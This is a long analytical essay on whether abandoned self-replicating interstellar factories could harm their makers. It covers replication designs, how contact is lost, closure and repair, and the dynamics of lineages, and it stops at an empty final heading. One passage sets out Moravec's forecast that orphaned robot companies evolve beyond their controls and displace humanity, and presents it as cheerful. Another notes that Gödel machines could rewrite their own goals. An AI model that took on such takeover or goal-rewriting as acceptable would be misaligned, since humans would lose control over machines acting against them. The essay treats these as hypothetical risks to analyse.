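# Abandoned self-replicating space probes: could their factories become a danger to the species that built them?

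## What are self-replicating probes, and how could abandoned ones threaten their makers?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft, or a set of machines travelling together, that can fly to another star and build working copies of itself from the material there. The copies fly on to further stars and do the same. No one has built such a probe. Many writers call it a "von Neumann probe", after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce.

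Writers on self-replicating probes have mostly asked how fast the probes could explore the galaxy, and why no alien ones seem to have reached us. They have paid less attention to what happens if the species that launched the probes (the makers) loses touch with them. Each probe builds a factory at its star, and the factory builds more probes. Could a factory that runs for thousands of years with nobody in charge, or shuts down and later restarts, harm the makers? The scenario is hypothetical, and different authors describe different parts of it.

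### How a machine can copy itself

Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses one set of instructions twice. It first follows them to build a new body, then copies them without interpreting them, as a photocopier copies a page, and attaches the copy to the new body. The instructions therefore don't need to contain a description of themselves, which would need to contain another description, and so on. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes von Neumann's simplest version, in which the body is a box of 80 by 400 squares on a grid and the instructions form a tail 150,000 squares long, taking up nearly five times as much room as the body.

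Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, put the scheme into symbols. Let I stand for the instructions, A for the part that copies them and B for the part that builds, and read the arrow as "creates":

I + A → I

I + B → A + B

Put together, the copier and the builder reproduce the whole system, instructions included:

I + A + B → I + A + B

A new machine therefore inherits whatever is in the instructions, including any mistakes.

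Von Neumann gave his self-replicating machine a stockroom full of finished parts. Freitas defends this by pointing out that people also need a supply of air, water and food around them to reproduce. But a probe at an unfamiliar star would find rock, ice and gas, and Freitas concedes that it would have to carry far more descriptive data than any replicating machine of his day. The self-replicating robots that Hein and Baxter list all assemble their copies from prefabricated parts. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make from local material, and whether a probe could get close enough to full closure is an open question.

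The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous in astronomy in 1980 by proposing von Neumann's machine as the payload of a starship. A 2026 survey of the debate on the website Centauri Dreams quotes his economic argument that after the first few launches, the probes would spread "with no further expense to the original species." This is the scheme's great attraction, but it could also lead to trouble, because probes that need no more money from their makers may not need anything else from them.

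### The parts and size of a probe

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, thinks such a probe would be a system of three parts, not one small machine that lands and splits in two, at least if it is built from technology we know. The first part is a collection of robots and small probes that explore the new star system and gather metals and volatiles. The second is a "slow assembler", which refines that material into components. The assembler uses the components to build the third and largest part, a factory or group of factories that can manufacture new robots and new assemblers.

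Each probe carries only the robots, the assembler, fuel and some raw materials. The factory never leaves its star, so each generation (one step of copying, from a parent factory to the factories its probes build) leaves behind a large industrial plant. The makers would be abandoning these plants.

Barlow takes the scale from Freitas, who enlarged Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a fusion-powered flyby of Barnard's star. Freitas's probe has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, about 94 per cent of it fusion fuel. It reproduces by means of a 443-tonne "seed", about one part in 24,000 of the launch mass (both ratios are calculated from his figures). The seed lands on a moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building a factory. The factory then makes one new probe every 500 years, with fuel mined from the giant planet's atmosphere.

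These numbers are rough, and their orders of magnitude are probably more reliable than the exact figures. Freitas says he is offering a plausibility sketch, not a blueprint. To guess which chemical elements the seed would contain, he took the average yearly material consumption of the United States from 1972 to 1976, removed items such as the carbon black used in car tyres, and scaled down the rest.

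Barlow changes some of the assumptions. A factory that spends longer building itself up first could produce a thousand probes instead of one, and he settles on 1,000 years as a round figure for the replication time, meaning the time from a probe's arrival to the launch of its own daughter probes. His probes fly at 1 per cent of the speed of light, where Freitas's reach 12 per cent, and they make hops of up to 100 light-years. The speed at which the frontier advances is then

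hop length ÷ (replication time + flight time) = 100 light-years ÷ (1,000 + 10,000 years),

or about 0.9 per cent of the speed of light. At that pace the machines cross the galaxy in something like ten million years. A single full-length hop takes twice as long as all of recorded human history. Barlow's plan assumes that Earth keeps sending instructions throughout, but he notes that the exploration, once under way, could continue without any human involvement.

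The system does not have to be very clever either. Its software must be very skilled at a narrow task, judging what an asteroid contains and whether the robots can haul it to the factory. Barlow thinks this does not require human-level initiative and judgement, and suggests that designers might want to deliberately limit the machines' intelligence.

### Machines that prepare a colony

Makers who want to live at other stars, not just explore them, might send settlement machines, which build a colony for inhabitants who arrive later or grow up there. Hein and Baxter call such a probe a "Founder". It uses local resources on a large scale, builds habitats in space or on a planet's surface, and may even terraform a planet, changing conditions across the whole of it. The colonists could follow in a huge crewed ship. They could also travel as frozen embryos, or as genetic data that a machine at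 the destination turns back into DNA. With embryos or genetic data, machines would have to raise the first generation of children without any adult to help.

Hein and Baxter expect Founders to rely on self-replication to start their industry. They also expect the work to demand at least as much general intelligence as open-ended scientific exploration, because a habitat can fail in many more ways, and people die when it does.

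If abandoned, a settlement machine is more worrying than an explorer, which has more or less finished its work once it has surveyed its system and launched its probes. The settlement machine still has reason to maintain its factory, keep digging and building, and reshape its surroundings for occupants who may never come. It also stores detailed information about what its makers' bodies need to stay alive.

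### Moravec's bankrupt company

Hans Moravec, a roboticist and then a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, described a scenario similar to the abandoned factory in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt of *Wired* magazine. Elon University keeps the central passage in a database of old predictions. In his scenario, companies staffed by robots look for cheap energy, cheap ore and light regulation, and find them in the asteroid belt. A small "seed colony" of robots goes there and uses local ore and sunlight to build whatever it needs, including more robots. It can do research too hazardous for Earth and radio the encrypted results home. The colony should cause no problems, because the parent company controls it and people control the parent company.

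Then the company goes out of business, leaving its research division unsupervised. Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

In Platt's article *Superhumanism*, the robots still have the drive to compete and be efficient that their owners programmed into them. In space, this drive sets off a runaway evolution of their abilities, and they soon convert all the local material into more machines and use all the available solar energy. Moravec expected the competition among them to be fairly benign. Robots would seldom go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces."

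"Benign" here refers only to how the robots treat each other. Moravec also predicted that the swarm would expand toward Earth, outstrip the machines that had stayed there, and eventually want the planet for its own purposes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he says in another extract that Elon University preserves. He was cheerful about this prospect, since he regarded the robots as humanity's children and thought the takeover would be quick and painless.

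*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), an essay from two years earlier, explains more of the mechanism. Moravec imagines that voters have made robot companies build the law into their own software. A division "orphaned" by the failure of its parent firm faces what he calls "enforced freedom". Far from people and taxes, it rarely meets a situation the built-in laws cover, and those laws matter less and less as it redesigns itself without human voters to direct the changes. The essay is gentler than the interview in places. Moravec expects compromises and mergers to settle most conflicts in space, and he thinks ex-companies would keep much of their old corporate law, since a reputation for decency is useful when everyone lives for ever. He even suggests that law-abiding companies might defend Earth. But he also says that an entity that falls behind its neighbours will probably get eaten, and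 that the same may happen to people who stay too long on Earth.

This is a confident forecast with no model behind it, and it assumes superintelligence and fierce competition, neither of which Barlow's slow, simple factories would need. The useful part is the trigger. An owner goes bankrupt, which is an everyday event and doesn't require the machines to rebel or anyone to sabotage them.

Moravec's setting was the solar system, though, where the robots are already close to Earth and a radio signal from the asteroid belt arrives in well under an hour. From even the nearest star, a signal takes more than four years and a ship takes decades at the least. That distance makes the machines easier to lose but also makes it harder for them to come back.

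### The chain of conditions

For an abandoned factory at another star to endanger its makers, five things have to be true:

1. The makers lose contact with the factory, and some of them survive to be harmed.
2. The factory keeps running, or restarts after a period of dormancy.
3. Its behaviour departs from what the makers want.
4. The factory, or something that it builds, can reach the makers.
5. The makers cannot stop it.

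If any one of these conditions fails, the makers are not in danger. A factory that wears out after two centuries is no threat after that, however hostile its software might have become. If the makers have died out, as in one of the cases Barlow considers, the machines can no longer harm them, though they may still threaten others.

The third condition can be met even if the machines never change, because what their makers want may change instead. For example, a factory that carries out a ten-thousand-year-old order to clear a site for a colony could endanger anyone who has since settled there.

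Long chains of conditions like this one tend to make a danger look small. To take invented numbers, if each of the five conditions had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 3 per cent of the time. Such sums need care because the conditions are related. A collapse that cuts the makers off from their machines probably also leaves them less able to fight the machines off, so a single event could meet two of the conditions.

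The other reason is that there may be a great many factories, and one bad one could be enough. If each has a chance p of satisfying all five conditions, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of N factories does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in 10,000, again purely for illustration, the result is about 1 per cent for 100 factories and about 78 per cent for 15,000, which is Barlow's count of the stars within 100 light-years of Earth. Real factories would not be independent, because they would share a design and would tend to fail or behave together. It would also be harder for distant ones to get home. The formula therefore doesn't estimate the actual risk, but it does show that a safeguard good enough for one factory may be far too weak for thousands.

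In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman raised the better-known fear about these machines, that they would consume the galaxy. They could threaten their makers even if they consumed far less.

### What "waking up" could mean

People use the phrase "wake up" for quite different ways that abandoned machines could become dangerous, and the differences affect what one should worry about.

In the simplest case, a dormant factory restarts and resumes production under its old instructions. This could happen when a timer runs out or a repair robot fixes a broken power line, and it doesn't require any change in the factory's purpose.

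"Waking up" can also mean that a working machine acquires aims of its own. Hein and Baxter describe a design that would allow this, called the Gödel machine. This program searches for proofs that a change to its own code would increase its lifetime reward, and makes the change when it finds one. It can rewrite any part of itself, including its definition of reward, so a probe that ran on it could in principle set its own goals. Hein and Baxter leave it as an open research question how anyone could be sure that such a machine would take no harmful actions. The Gödel machine is still theoretical, however, and a designer who followed Barlow's advice to limit the machines' intelligence would not put one aboard.

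A machine might also become conscious, meaning that it begins to have experiences. Moravec sidestepped this question in his conversation with Platt. He said a robot that understands people well enough could act as if it were conscious and claim to be, and he asked how anyone would prove otherwise. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that large computer networks might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities. This is a claim about ability, though "wake up" can suggest consciousness. A network could become brilliant without feeling anything, and people could not infer its goals from its intelligence alone.

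A factory does not have to be conscious to endanger its makers. None of the five conditions requires consciousness, and a mining robot with no inner life can take apart an inhabited moon. A factory with its own aims would be harder to predict and perhaps harder to stop, but such aims are not necessary either, since restarting under outdated orders can be enough to meet the second and third conditions.

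## Why would the makers lose contact with their machines?

Signals travel no faster than light, so the makers can't monitor a factory at another star in real time. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light-years away. A fault report from a factory there would take more than four years to arrive, and the makers would then wait at least another 8.4 years to learn whether their reply had helped. Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who writes about contact with extraterrestrials, raises this problem in an essay on the website Centauri Dreams. He also sees an advantage in the distance, because a probe that its makers can't control would be very far from them.

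The delay is proportional to the distance. The third column below is based on an assumed working life of 40 years, and the fourth on Barlow's replication time of 1,000 years.

| Distance | Round trip | Complete exchanges in one career | Complete exchanges before the factory launches probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | 4 | 119 |
| 20 light-years | 40 years | 1 | 25 |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 0 | 5 |

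If a factory were 4.2 light-years away, a single team could diagnose slow faults and see the results of several of its decisions. At 20 light-years, an engineer might send a question in her first week at work and get the answer as she retires. At 100, the people who sent the question would die before the reply came, so only an institution could supervise the factory. But Barlow's factories are also slow, so even at 100 light-years the makers could exchange five rounds of messages with one before it launched anything. That is enough to decide whether it should launch, but the makers could do nothing about a software fault that wrecked the factory in an afternoon.

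So delay limits control without ending contact. Barlow would send the first probes to the nearest 10 to 100 stars, all within about 20 light-years, and he thinks we could already build transmitters and receivers that work over 100 light-years. Further out, each factory would report to and take instructions from the factory that sent it, so messages would reach Earth by relay. He is less sure that radio would be fast enough for full software updates, and he imagines small courier probes carrying them at a tenth of the speed of light, which would take 1,000 years to cover 100 light-years.

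Relays also add places where the link can break. If each factory in a line had a 99 per cent chance of working at a given moment (an invented figure), a line of 10 would work about 90 per cent of the time and a line of 100 only about 37 per cent. But neighbouring factories in Barlow's plan also communicate with each other, so messages could probably go round a broken one.

Some makers might decide that staying in contact isn't worth the effort. *Robotic Networks Among the Stars* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) describes a proposal by John Mathews of Pennsylvania State University for a wave of exploring robots that needs no continual monitoring, because two-way communication becomes less useful as the distance grows. Such makers could lose contact while their equipment still worked.

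### Broken radios and badly aimed antennas

NASA nearly lost Voyager 2 within a year of launching it in 1977. According to Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications*, an automatic fault-protection program switched the spacecraft from its main radio receiver to the backup in April 1978, and the backup turned out to have a failed capacitor. Controllers switched back to the main receiver, but it soon failed too. Nobody could command the spacecraft for seven days, until the program switched to the damaged backup again, which controllers have had to use ever since.

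A healthy Voyager receiver can follow a signal across a band about 100 kilohertz wide. Voyager 2's damaged receiver needs a signal within 100 hertz of the right frequency, and that frequency shifts by about 100 hertz whenever the receiver's temperature changes by a quarter of a degree. Controllers search for the frequency about twice a week. After a change on board that affects the temperature, they may wait up to three days before sending any commands. Voyager 2 can still receive commands because people on the ground learned how its receiver behaves and kept adjusting to it. A self-replicating factory could build itself a new receiver, but its software would first have to diagnose the fault.

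A probe can also lose contact when its radio works but its antenna points the wrong way. On 21 July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. JPL, which runs the mission, reports in its *NASA Mission Update* (2023) that the spacecraft could then neither receive commands nor send data back. By 1 August, NASA had picked up a faint carrier signal, which showed that the spacecraft was still operating. Controllers then used an antenna in Canberra to send a powerful command to turn the spacecraft back towards Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers waited 37 hours for the result. Full contact resumed on 4 August.

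If this command had failed, NASA could have waited for Voyager 2 to reset its orientation, which it does automatically several times a year. The next reset was due on 15 October. At Proxima Centauri, the makers' command and the reply would take 8.4 years instead of 37 hours. An automatic reset would work equally well at any distance, provided the stored information about where to point was still right, which isn't guaranteed. According to NASA's *Radio Contact with Voyager 1 Re-Established*, Voyager 1 went quiet in 1979 after an optical sensor locked on to Alpha Centauri instead of the star Canopus, leaving the antenna facing away from Earth.

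### Forgetting how to command a machine

Unlike the Voyager probes, the International Sun-Earth Explorer 3 (ISEE-3) was left without a skilled team on Earth. NASA launched it in 1978, then sent it to study comets and renamed it the International Cometary Explorer. It later followed an orbit round the Sun slightly faster than Earth's, which would bring it back to Earth in August 2014. After 1999 NASA stopped tracking it, closed its control centre and got rid of the special equipment needed to communicate with it, according to eoPortal's *ISEE-3*.

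NASA abandoned the spacecraft in the belief that it was off, but it went on transmitting. When NASA looked for the signal in 2008, it was easy to find. As a likely explanation, The Planetary Society's *IT'S ALIVE!* suggests that the person responsible for switching off the transmitters during the last session may never have sent the command.

By early 2014, engineers had spent months studying old technical documents and thought they could understand the spacecraft's data. But they could not send it commands, because NASA had removed the necessary transmitters from its deep-space antennas in 1999. For *ICE/ISEE-3 to return to an Earth no longer capable of speaking*, Lakdawalla (2014) asked one of the leaders of the attempt what new transmitters would cost. He told her that the antennas' operators had rejected the idea before estimating the cost.

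In May 2014, a private group used communication details from NASA to contact ISEE-3 through the Arecibo radio telescope, as Physics Today's *Contact reestablished with ISEE-3 spacecraft* (2014) reports. The spacecraft responded to commands, but its engines would not fire on the second and third attempts, so the plan to bring it back into Earth orbit failed. Smithsonian Magazine's *It's a Sad Day for ISEE-3* suggests that the spacecraft was out of fuel or broken.

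NASA lost the ability to command this machine after only about 15 years of neglect, without a war or collapse, and while many of the old technical documents were still around. The amateurs' success is encouraging, but it depended on those documents. A factory might also obey only messages that carry a secret code, so that strangers can't take it over. If the makers lost the code, they couldn't regain control by building a bigger telescope.

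### How long would an institution last?

Staying in contact with the machines requires continued funding. Moravec's robots lost their owner through bankruptcy, but a public programme can also fade away gradually. The Voyager team shrank from about 300 people in 1989 to 10 in 2002, and Ludwig and Taylor say the smaller team limits how far the project can plan unusual activities or respond when something goes wrong. Michaud argues that no technological programme continues indefinitely, and that if the first few probes found no habitable planet, their makers might drop the whole effort, as the United States dropped the Apollo Moon landings. Some of his readers objected that space exploration as a whole continued after Apollo. That is true, but new missions to Mars don't restore contact with an old machine that nobody is monitoring.

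A simple calculation gives a sense of the timescales. Suppose the institution that looks after the machines has the same chance q of ending every year, and that each year's chance is independent of all the others. The probability that it lasts t years is then

(1 − q)^t.

If the institution has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. If the annual chance of failure is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving that long falls to about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000. These failure rates are illustrations, not estimates.

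Even at the lower yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, an institution would probably not outlast the longer flights. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a probe needs about 437 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and the institution has a 64 per cent chance of still existing when news of the arrival reaches it four years later. A flight to a star 20 light-years away takes 2,000 years, and the institution has about a 14 per cent chance of outlasting it. For one of Barlow's full 100-light-year hops, the chance is about 0.005 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting through one such hop and the 1,000 years of building that follow, an institution would need a yearly risk of about one in 16,000.

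The assumption of a constant, independent risk is clearly too simple. Institutions are more likely to close during wars or after disappointing results, and one that has lasted for centuries may be more likely to survive than a new one. Successors can also take over the work. If five institutions could each command the machines, and each had a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one survived. This again assumes independence, but a disaster that destroyed one of them could easily destroy all five.

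### Collapse, extinction and deliberate silence

The makers' society could fail. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls self-replicating probes "practically immune to societal death," because they can continue their mission after the society that sent them is gone. He also guesses that a species could build such probes within 200 to 500 years of its technological take-off, so a society would not have to be old or stable to launch machines that outlast it. Wiley treats the probes' immunity as true by definition, which is justified only if they need nothing from home.

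Wiley also discusses a model by McInnes in which expansion causes the collapse. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year has to spread outward faster and faster to avoid crowding, and it cannot spread faster than light. McInnes calculates that it would reach this limit after about 8,000 years, roughly 300 light-years from home, and then become crowded and collapse. When Wiley repeated the calculation with a frontier that advances at 5 per cent of the speed of light, the population reached its limit after 7,000 years, only 15 light-years from home. He doubts that a civilisation would keep growing like this, since the human population already seems to be levelling off.

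He also suspects that the distances between stars would stop a collapse from spreading to other systems. In that case part of the makers' species could survive while another part collapsed. But the survivors might not be the ones with the transmitters and codes. People on a planet that had lost its industry might rebuild it a thousand years later without knowing that their ancestors' factories existed. Extinction would cut contact more completely, but it would leave no makers to endanger.

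Makers could also stop transmitting on purpose. A government might object to the project, or fear that a powerful beam would reveal its planet's position to someone hostile. To be able to resume contact later, the makers would need to maintain transmitters they weren't using and train people to operate them. NASA's treatment of ISEE-3 suggests they wouldn't do so for long.

### What can anyone infer from silence?

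In all these cases, the factory receives no messages. Engineers have already had to decide how a spacecraft should respond to this. Ludwig and Taylor explain that controllers usually send each Voyager a command every week to reset a timer. If the timer runs out before the spacecraft recognises a valid command, its software treats the silence as a fault in its own equipment and switches through the backup units one after another to restore reception. After four unsuccessful rounds, it stops trying and starts a stored programme of observations meant to run until the spacecraft stops working.

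The presumption that the receiver has failed can be wrong, because the timer measures only the time since the last valid command. Ludwig and Taylor note that a mistake on the ground, such as failing to send the weekly reset, triggers the same response as a broken receiver.

A factory could do somewhat better by having one of its robots transmit a test signal from elsewhere in the system to check the receiver. It could also exchange records with neighbouring factories. If several of them lost Earth at about the same time, the trouble would probably be at Earth's end. But even with a working receiver, a factory couldn't tell whether the civilisation had died, gone bankrupt, lost interest or gone into hiding. Silence is almost equally likely in each case, so it hardly changes their relative odds. A longer silence makes temporary causes, such as a misdirected antenna, less plausible, but it doesn't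 help to tell the permanent ones apart. Designers can reasonably respond to silence in opposite ways. Voyager's stored programme carries on without contact, whereas Barlow would have his factories stop building after a long enough silence.

Makers could also lose contact because they no longer understand their machines. In October 2024, communication with Voyager 1 seemed to stop entirely. Engineers suspected that its fault protection had turned off the main transmitter and switched to a much fainter one on a different frequency. The probe had not used that transmitter to communicate with Earth since 1981, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter*. The engineers sent a command to check and were back in contact two days later. They could do this because they still understood a machine from the 1970s well. Makers who had inherited a factory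 from ancestors a thousand years earlier might not know that it had a second transmitter.

A factory that goes silent may have stopped, in which case it needs no attention, or it may have a broken transmitter and still be building probes. A factory with a broken transmitter might still receive an order to stop, but it couldn't acknowledge the order. The makers could send a ship to check, but at 1 per cent of the speed of light it would take 2,000 years to reach a factory 20 light-years away.

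### Colonists who never arrive

Machines sent to prepare a settlement can also lose contact with their makers because the colonists never arrive. If the colonists are to follow in a separate ship, it may not be due to launch until centuries after the machines leave. A bankruptcy, a change of government or a war could cancel the launch, or the ship could fail on the way. If the makers have also stopped transmitting, the machines will not receive the news.

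Some plans avoid this weakness. Wiley suggests that a civilisation of computerised minds might travel in the exploring ships themselves, so the machines would not have to wait for colonists to follow. Machines carrying frozen embryos would not have to wait either. But colonists can still die out after they arrive. Wiley adds the death of colonies to an existing model of galactic settlement, and his simulated map includes sites that someone once reached but that are now empty.

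A crewed ship on a 2,000-year voyage could easily arrive a century or two late. After 150 years of waiting, the machines at the destination would have no way to tell whether the ship was late or had never left.

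## Could an unattended factory keep working for centuries?

Machines wear out, so a factory that nobody visits can keep working for centuries only if it replaces its own parts. How long it lasts depends largely on its closure, the share of its parts that it can make from local material. Any other parts must come from a stock sent from home, and nobody will send more once the makers have lost contact.

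Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada who is trying to develop self-replicating machines, argues in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that a self-replicating system needs closure in energy and information as well as in materials. The factory's power plant has to produce more energy than the factory uses, including the energy needed to mine material for the next power plant and build it. The factory also has to store instructions for every part, in memory that it can build itself.

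### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team worked out how a self-replicating factory might operate on the Moon. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the National Space Society's copy of the study, describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land with only local resources and established methods of processing them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) adds that the seed would unpack itself and grow outward as a disc, a shape that keeps transport distances short, until it reached a preset size.

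Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who has spent his career in industrial process engineering, says the study assumed about 90 to 96 per cent closure, with the rest coming from Earth. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) points out that the missing few per cent are the hardest things to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation.

An unattended factory would have trouble making even the plastic coating on its wires. Almost all electrical insulation on Earth is organic polymer from the petrochemical industry, which relies on carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years. Glass fibre, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are brittle and heavy, and the factory would need quite different machinery to apply them to fine wires. Chips would be even harder to make, because a chip plant needs tens of thousands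 of specialised inputs. Making the last 4 per cent of a factory's parts could therefore require more industry than making all the rest.

Other items are hard to make because a factory must already have one to make another. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, and making that lining requires a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop in detail, starting from raw rock. A probe could carry its first furnace from home, but that furnace would have to produce an equally good lining before its own wore out.

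Freitas's interstellar probe would have to be more self-sufficient than the lunar factory, since it would be many light-years from any supplier. He assumed roughly a tenfold improvement on 1980 space and manufacturing technology. Borgue and Hein criticize him in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) for giving no concrete system architecture to show that the scheme was feasible.

Borgue and Hein started instead from technology that exists or soon could. Their 70-kilogram probe makes 47 kilograms of each copy from asteroid material, or about two-thirds (they round this to 70 per cent). It prints its mechanical parts from "metal clay", a mixture of metal powder and an organic binder. The probe's makers have to supply the computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells and wiring for every copy, because the machines that print electronics are too heavy and complicated for such a small probe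 to reproduce.

Their design couldn't go to another star because it runs on sunlight, which falls from 1,374 watts per square metre near Earth to about 50 near Jupiter, and asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium to fuel a reactor easily. It would also need people on Earth to manage some of its functions, so it might stop soon after losing contact, even with plenty of parts left.

### What happens when the spare parts run out

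Borgue and Hein acknowledge that their probe could not copy itself indefinitely, because it would run out of the parts it brought. Suppose the first probe sets off with a tonne of these parts. At 23 kilograms a copy, that is enough for 43 copies. The limit is the same if the factory passes some of the stock to its daughters, since they cannot add to it. Repairs use up the same stock. If a factory built no probes and replaced its own electronics once every ten years, the 43 sets would last 430 years.

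A larger machine needs a larger stock of parts from home. If Freitas's 443-tonne seed could make 96 per cent of each copy by mass, every copy would still need nearly 18 tonnes of those parts. At 90 per cent, it would need about 44 tonnes, and the parts for ten copies would weigh as much as the seed.

But the hardest parts to make are often light. Borgue and Hein note that chips tend to have a low mass. A probe that could make everything else could therefore carry enough chips for repairs over a very long time, provided that they still worked after centuries in storage.

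### Is the technology close?

Ellery would build computers from vacuum tubes, the glass valves that came before transistors, instead of chips. A factory could make the tubes from a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, under much less demanding conditions than chips require. Because the tubes are bulky, he would wire them as analogue neural networks to reduce the number needed. For insulation, he proposes glass, ceramics and silicone plastics, which the factory could make from silicon and simple gases while recycling the hydrochloric acid the process needs.

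His laboratory results are more modest than the word "imminent" suggests. By 2022 his group had 3D-printed an electric motor, but its coils were conventionally wound and it needed some assembly by hand. The group had also deposited molten aluminium alloy on silicone plastic, a step towards printing both materials in one part. It had used a printed motor and gears in a simple demonstration of self-assembling panels, but had not yet printed the vacuum tubes.

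Ellery focuses on motors and electronics because he regards every robot in the factory as a set of motors controlled by a computer. He thinks that once a system can print both, the rest follows. Marinko thinks the trouble starts earlier, with turning rubble into pure material for the printers. On Earth, methods for concentrating useful minerals rely on gravity, water or air. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might work on an asteroid, but no one has demonstrated them there on an industrial scale, and they work poorly on fine, clinging dust.

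Some of this objection applies only to asteroids. The NASA team's factory and Freitas's would both stand on moons, which have some gravity. Readers of Marinko's essay also pointed out that some asteroids are largely nickel and iron, and that carbon-rich meteorites contain about 3 to 5 per cent organic matter. But a factory would still have to turn these raw materials into parts such as insulated wire. Ellery has published the chemical reactions for many of the steps, but this doesn't show that one small, unattended plant could run them all for centuries.

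In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, published three years after his first paper, Ellery (2025) still described self-replication as a near-term capability. He considers the Moon an ideal manufacturing base and argues that a self-replicating system could build nuclear reactors there from lunar material, so it would not depend on sunlight. His argument is only about feasibility, and self-expanding lunar industry remains a proposal. In July 2026, Marinko was still asking whether anyone had drawn up a full plan for turning asteroid rock into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth, even for a single metal such as iron.

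Working hardware is much less advanced. The RepRap, which inspired Ellery, is a 3D printer that can make many of its own plastic parts. Borgue and Hein mention another printer that has made plastic components aboard the International Space Station since 2016. Neither machine mines its own raw material or makes its own electronics.

One of Marinko's readers objected that a civilisation able to send probes to the stars would have solved these problems. That may be true of its factories at home, where specialists can replace whatever breaks. But it might launch probes that cannot make everything they need, expecting to send more supplies or designs later.

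### Ageing and repair

Even a factory with full closure, meaning it can make all its own parts, has to repair itself faster than it decays. Marinko says engineers have almost no evidence about machines more than about 50 years old, and the Voyagers have lasted that long partly by using backup equipment and switching off instruments. Over thousands of years, radiation damages materials, metals slowly deform under load, and atoms diffuse through soldered joints. Tin and zinc can grow fine whiskers, and bare metal surfaces can weld together in a vacuum.

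Marinko lists these as dangers during the flight, but most of them would also affect a factory that had shut down. Shutting down prevents wear on the moving parts, but radiation and diffusion continue, and the damage builds up if the repair machines are off too. A factory that keeps a few repair robots running is probably more likely to restart than one that shuts down completely.

Ellery argues that self-repair comes "for free" with self-replication, because a factory that can make all its parts can also replace them. This is right as far as it goes, but Marinko notes that the repair systems age as well. The factory therefore has to replace its machines, including the ones that do the repairs, at least as fast as they fail. Freitas and Merkle give the standard formula for a population of replicators:

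R = b − m

Here b is the average number of new machines that each existing machine produces per year, and m is the fraction of machines that fail per year. The population grows exponentially if R is above zero and shrinks exponentially if it is below zero.

Suppose an abandoned factory has 1,000 robots. Each year 5 per cent fail, and the rest build enough new ones to replace 4 per cent. After ten years the factory still has about 900 robots and looks healthy. After a century it has about 370, and after five centuries only seven. If it could build robots slightly faster than they failed, it could last as long as its energy and raw materials.

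### A factory that survives and a lineage that spreads

A factory could repair itself for thousands of years without ever producing a working daughter probe, since rebuilding a pump is much easier than building and fueling a starship. A lineage could also continue with short-lived factories, provided each one launched enough probes before it failed.

Launching probes also gives the machines room to multiply. Freitas and Merkle explain that units on the surface of a moon soon crowd each other. If the units are hexagonal, exponential growth stops after five generations, and after that only the units at the edge of the colony have room to reproduce.

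For a lineage to persist, each factory must leave more than one working successor on average:

daughters launched × chance that each becomes a working factory > 1

If each factory builds ten daughters, more than 10 per cent of them must succeed for the lineage to last. At 8 per cent, each factory leaves an average of 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 successors, and the lineage eventually dies out. At 20 per cent, the average is 10 × 0.20 = 2, so the expected number of factories doubles each generation. The table shows the expected size of each generation, starting from 100 factories.

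| Generation | 8 per cent success | 20 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 200 |
| 5 | 33 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 11 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1 | about 105 million |

These are averages, and a lineage that starts from a single factory can die out by chance. If failures are independent, even a 20 per cent success rate leaves an 11 per cent chance that all ten of the first daughters fail, and about a one in six chance that the lineage dies out at some point.

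A daughter has to survive the flight, establish itself at the new star and then build a complete factory. If it has a 43 per cent chance of getting through each stage, its overall chance is about 8 per cent. At 58 per cent per stage, its overall chance is about 20 per cent. Moderate improvements in reliability could therefore turn a lineage that would die out into one that spreads through thousands of stars, and nobody has the data to say which a real design would produce.

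Ellery doubts that such failures would prevent the probes from spreading. He calculates that if every probe made two more in each generation, there would be 424 billion after 24 generations. His formula assumes that every copy works and that old probes go on reproducing. If half the copies failed, the same formula would give about 34 million probes, over 12,000 times fewer but still a huge number.

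The philosopher Kent Peacock is more pessimistic. In *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), he suggests that probes would face one threat after another, and that the number of survivors would fall as a power of the number of threats. If the power were two, ten times as many threats would leave a hundredth as many survivors. But he takes this pattern from fields such as scientific publishing and professional golf, and offers it only as a working hypothesis. Self-replicating probes can also replace their losses, so to wipe them out, the threats would have to destroy them faster than they reproduced.

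### Would accumulated errors end the lineage?

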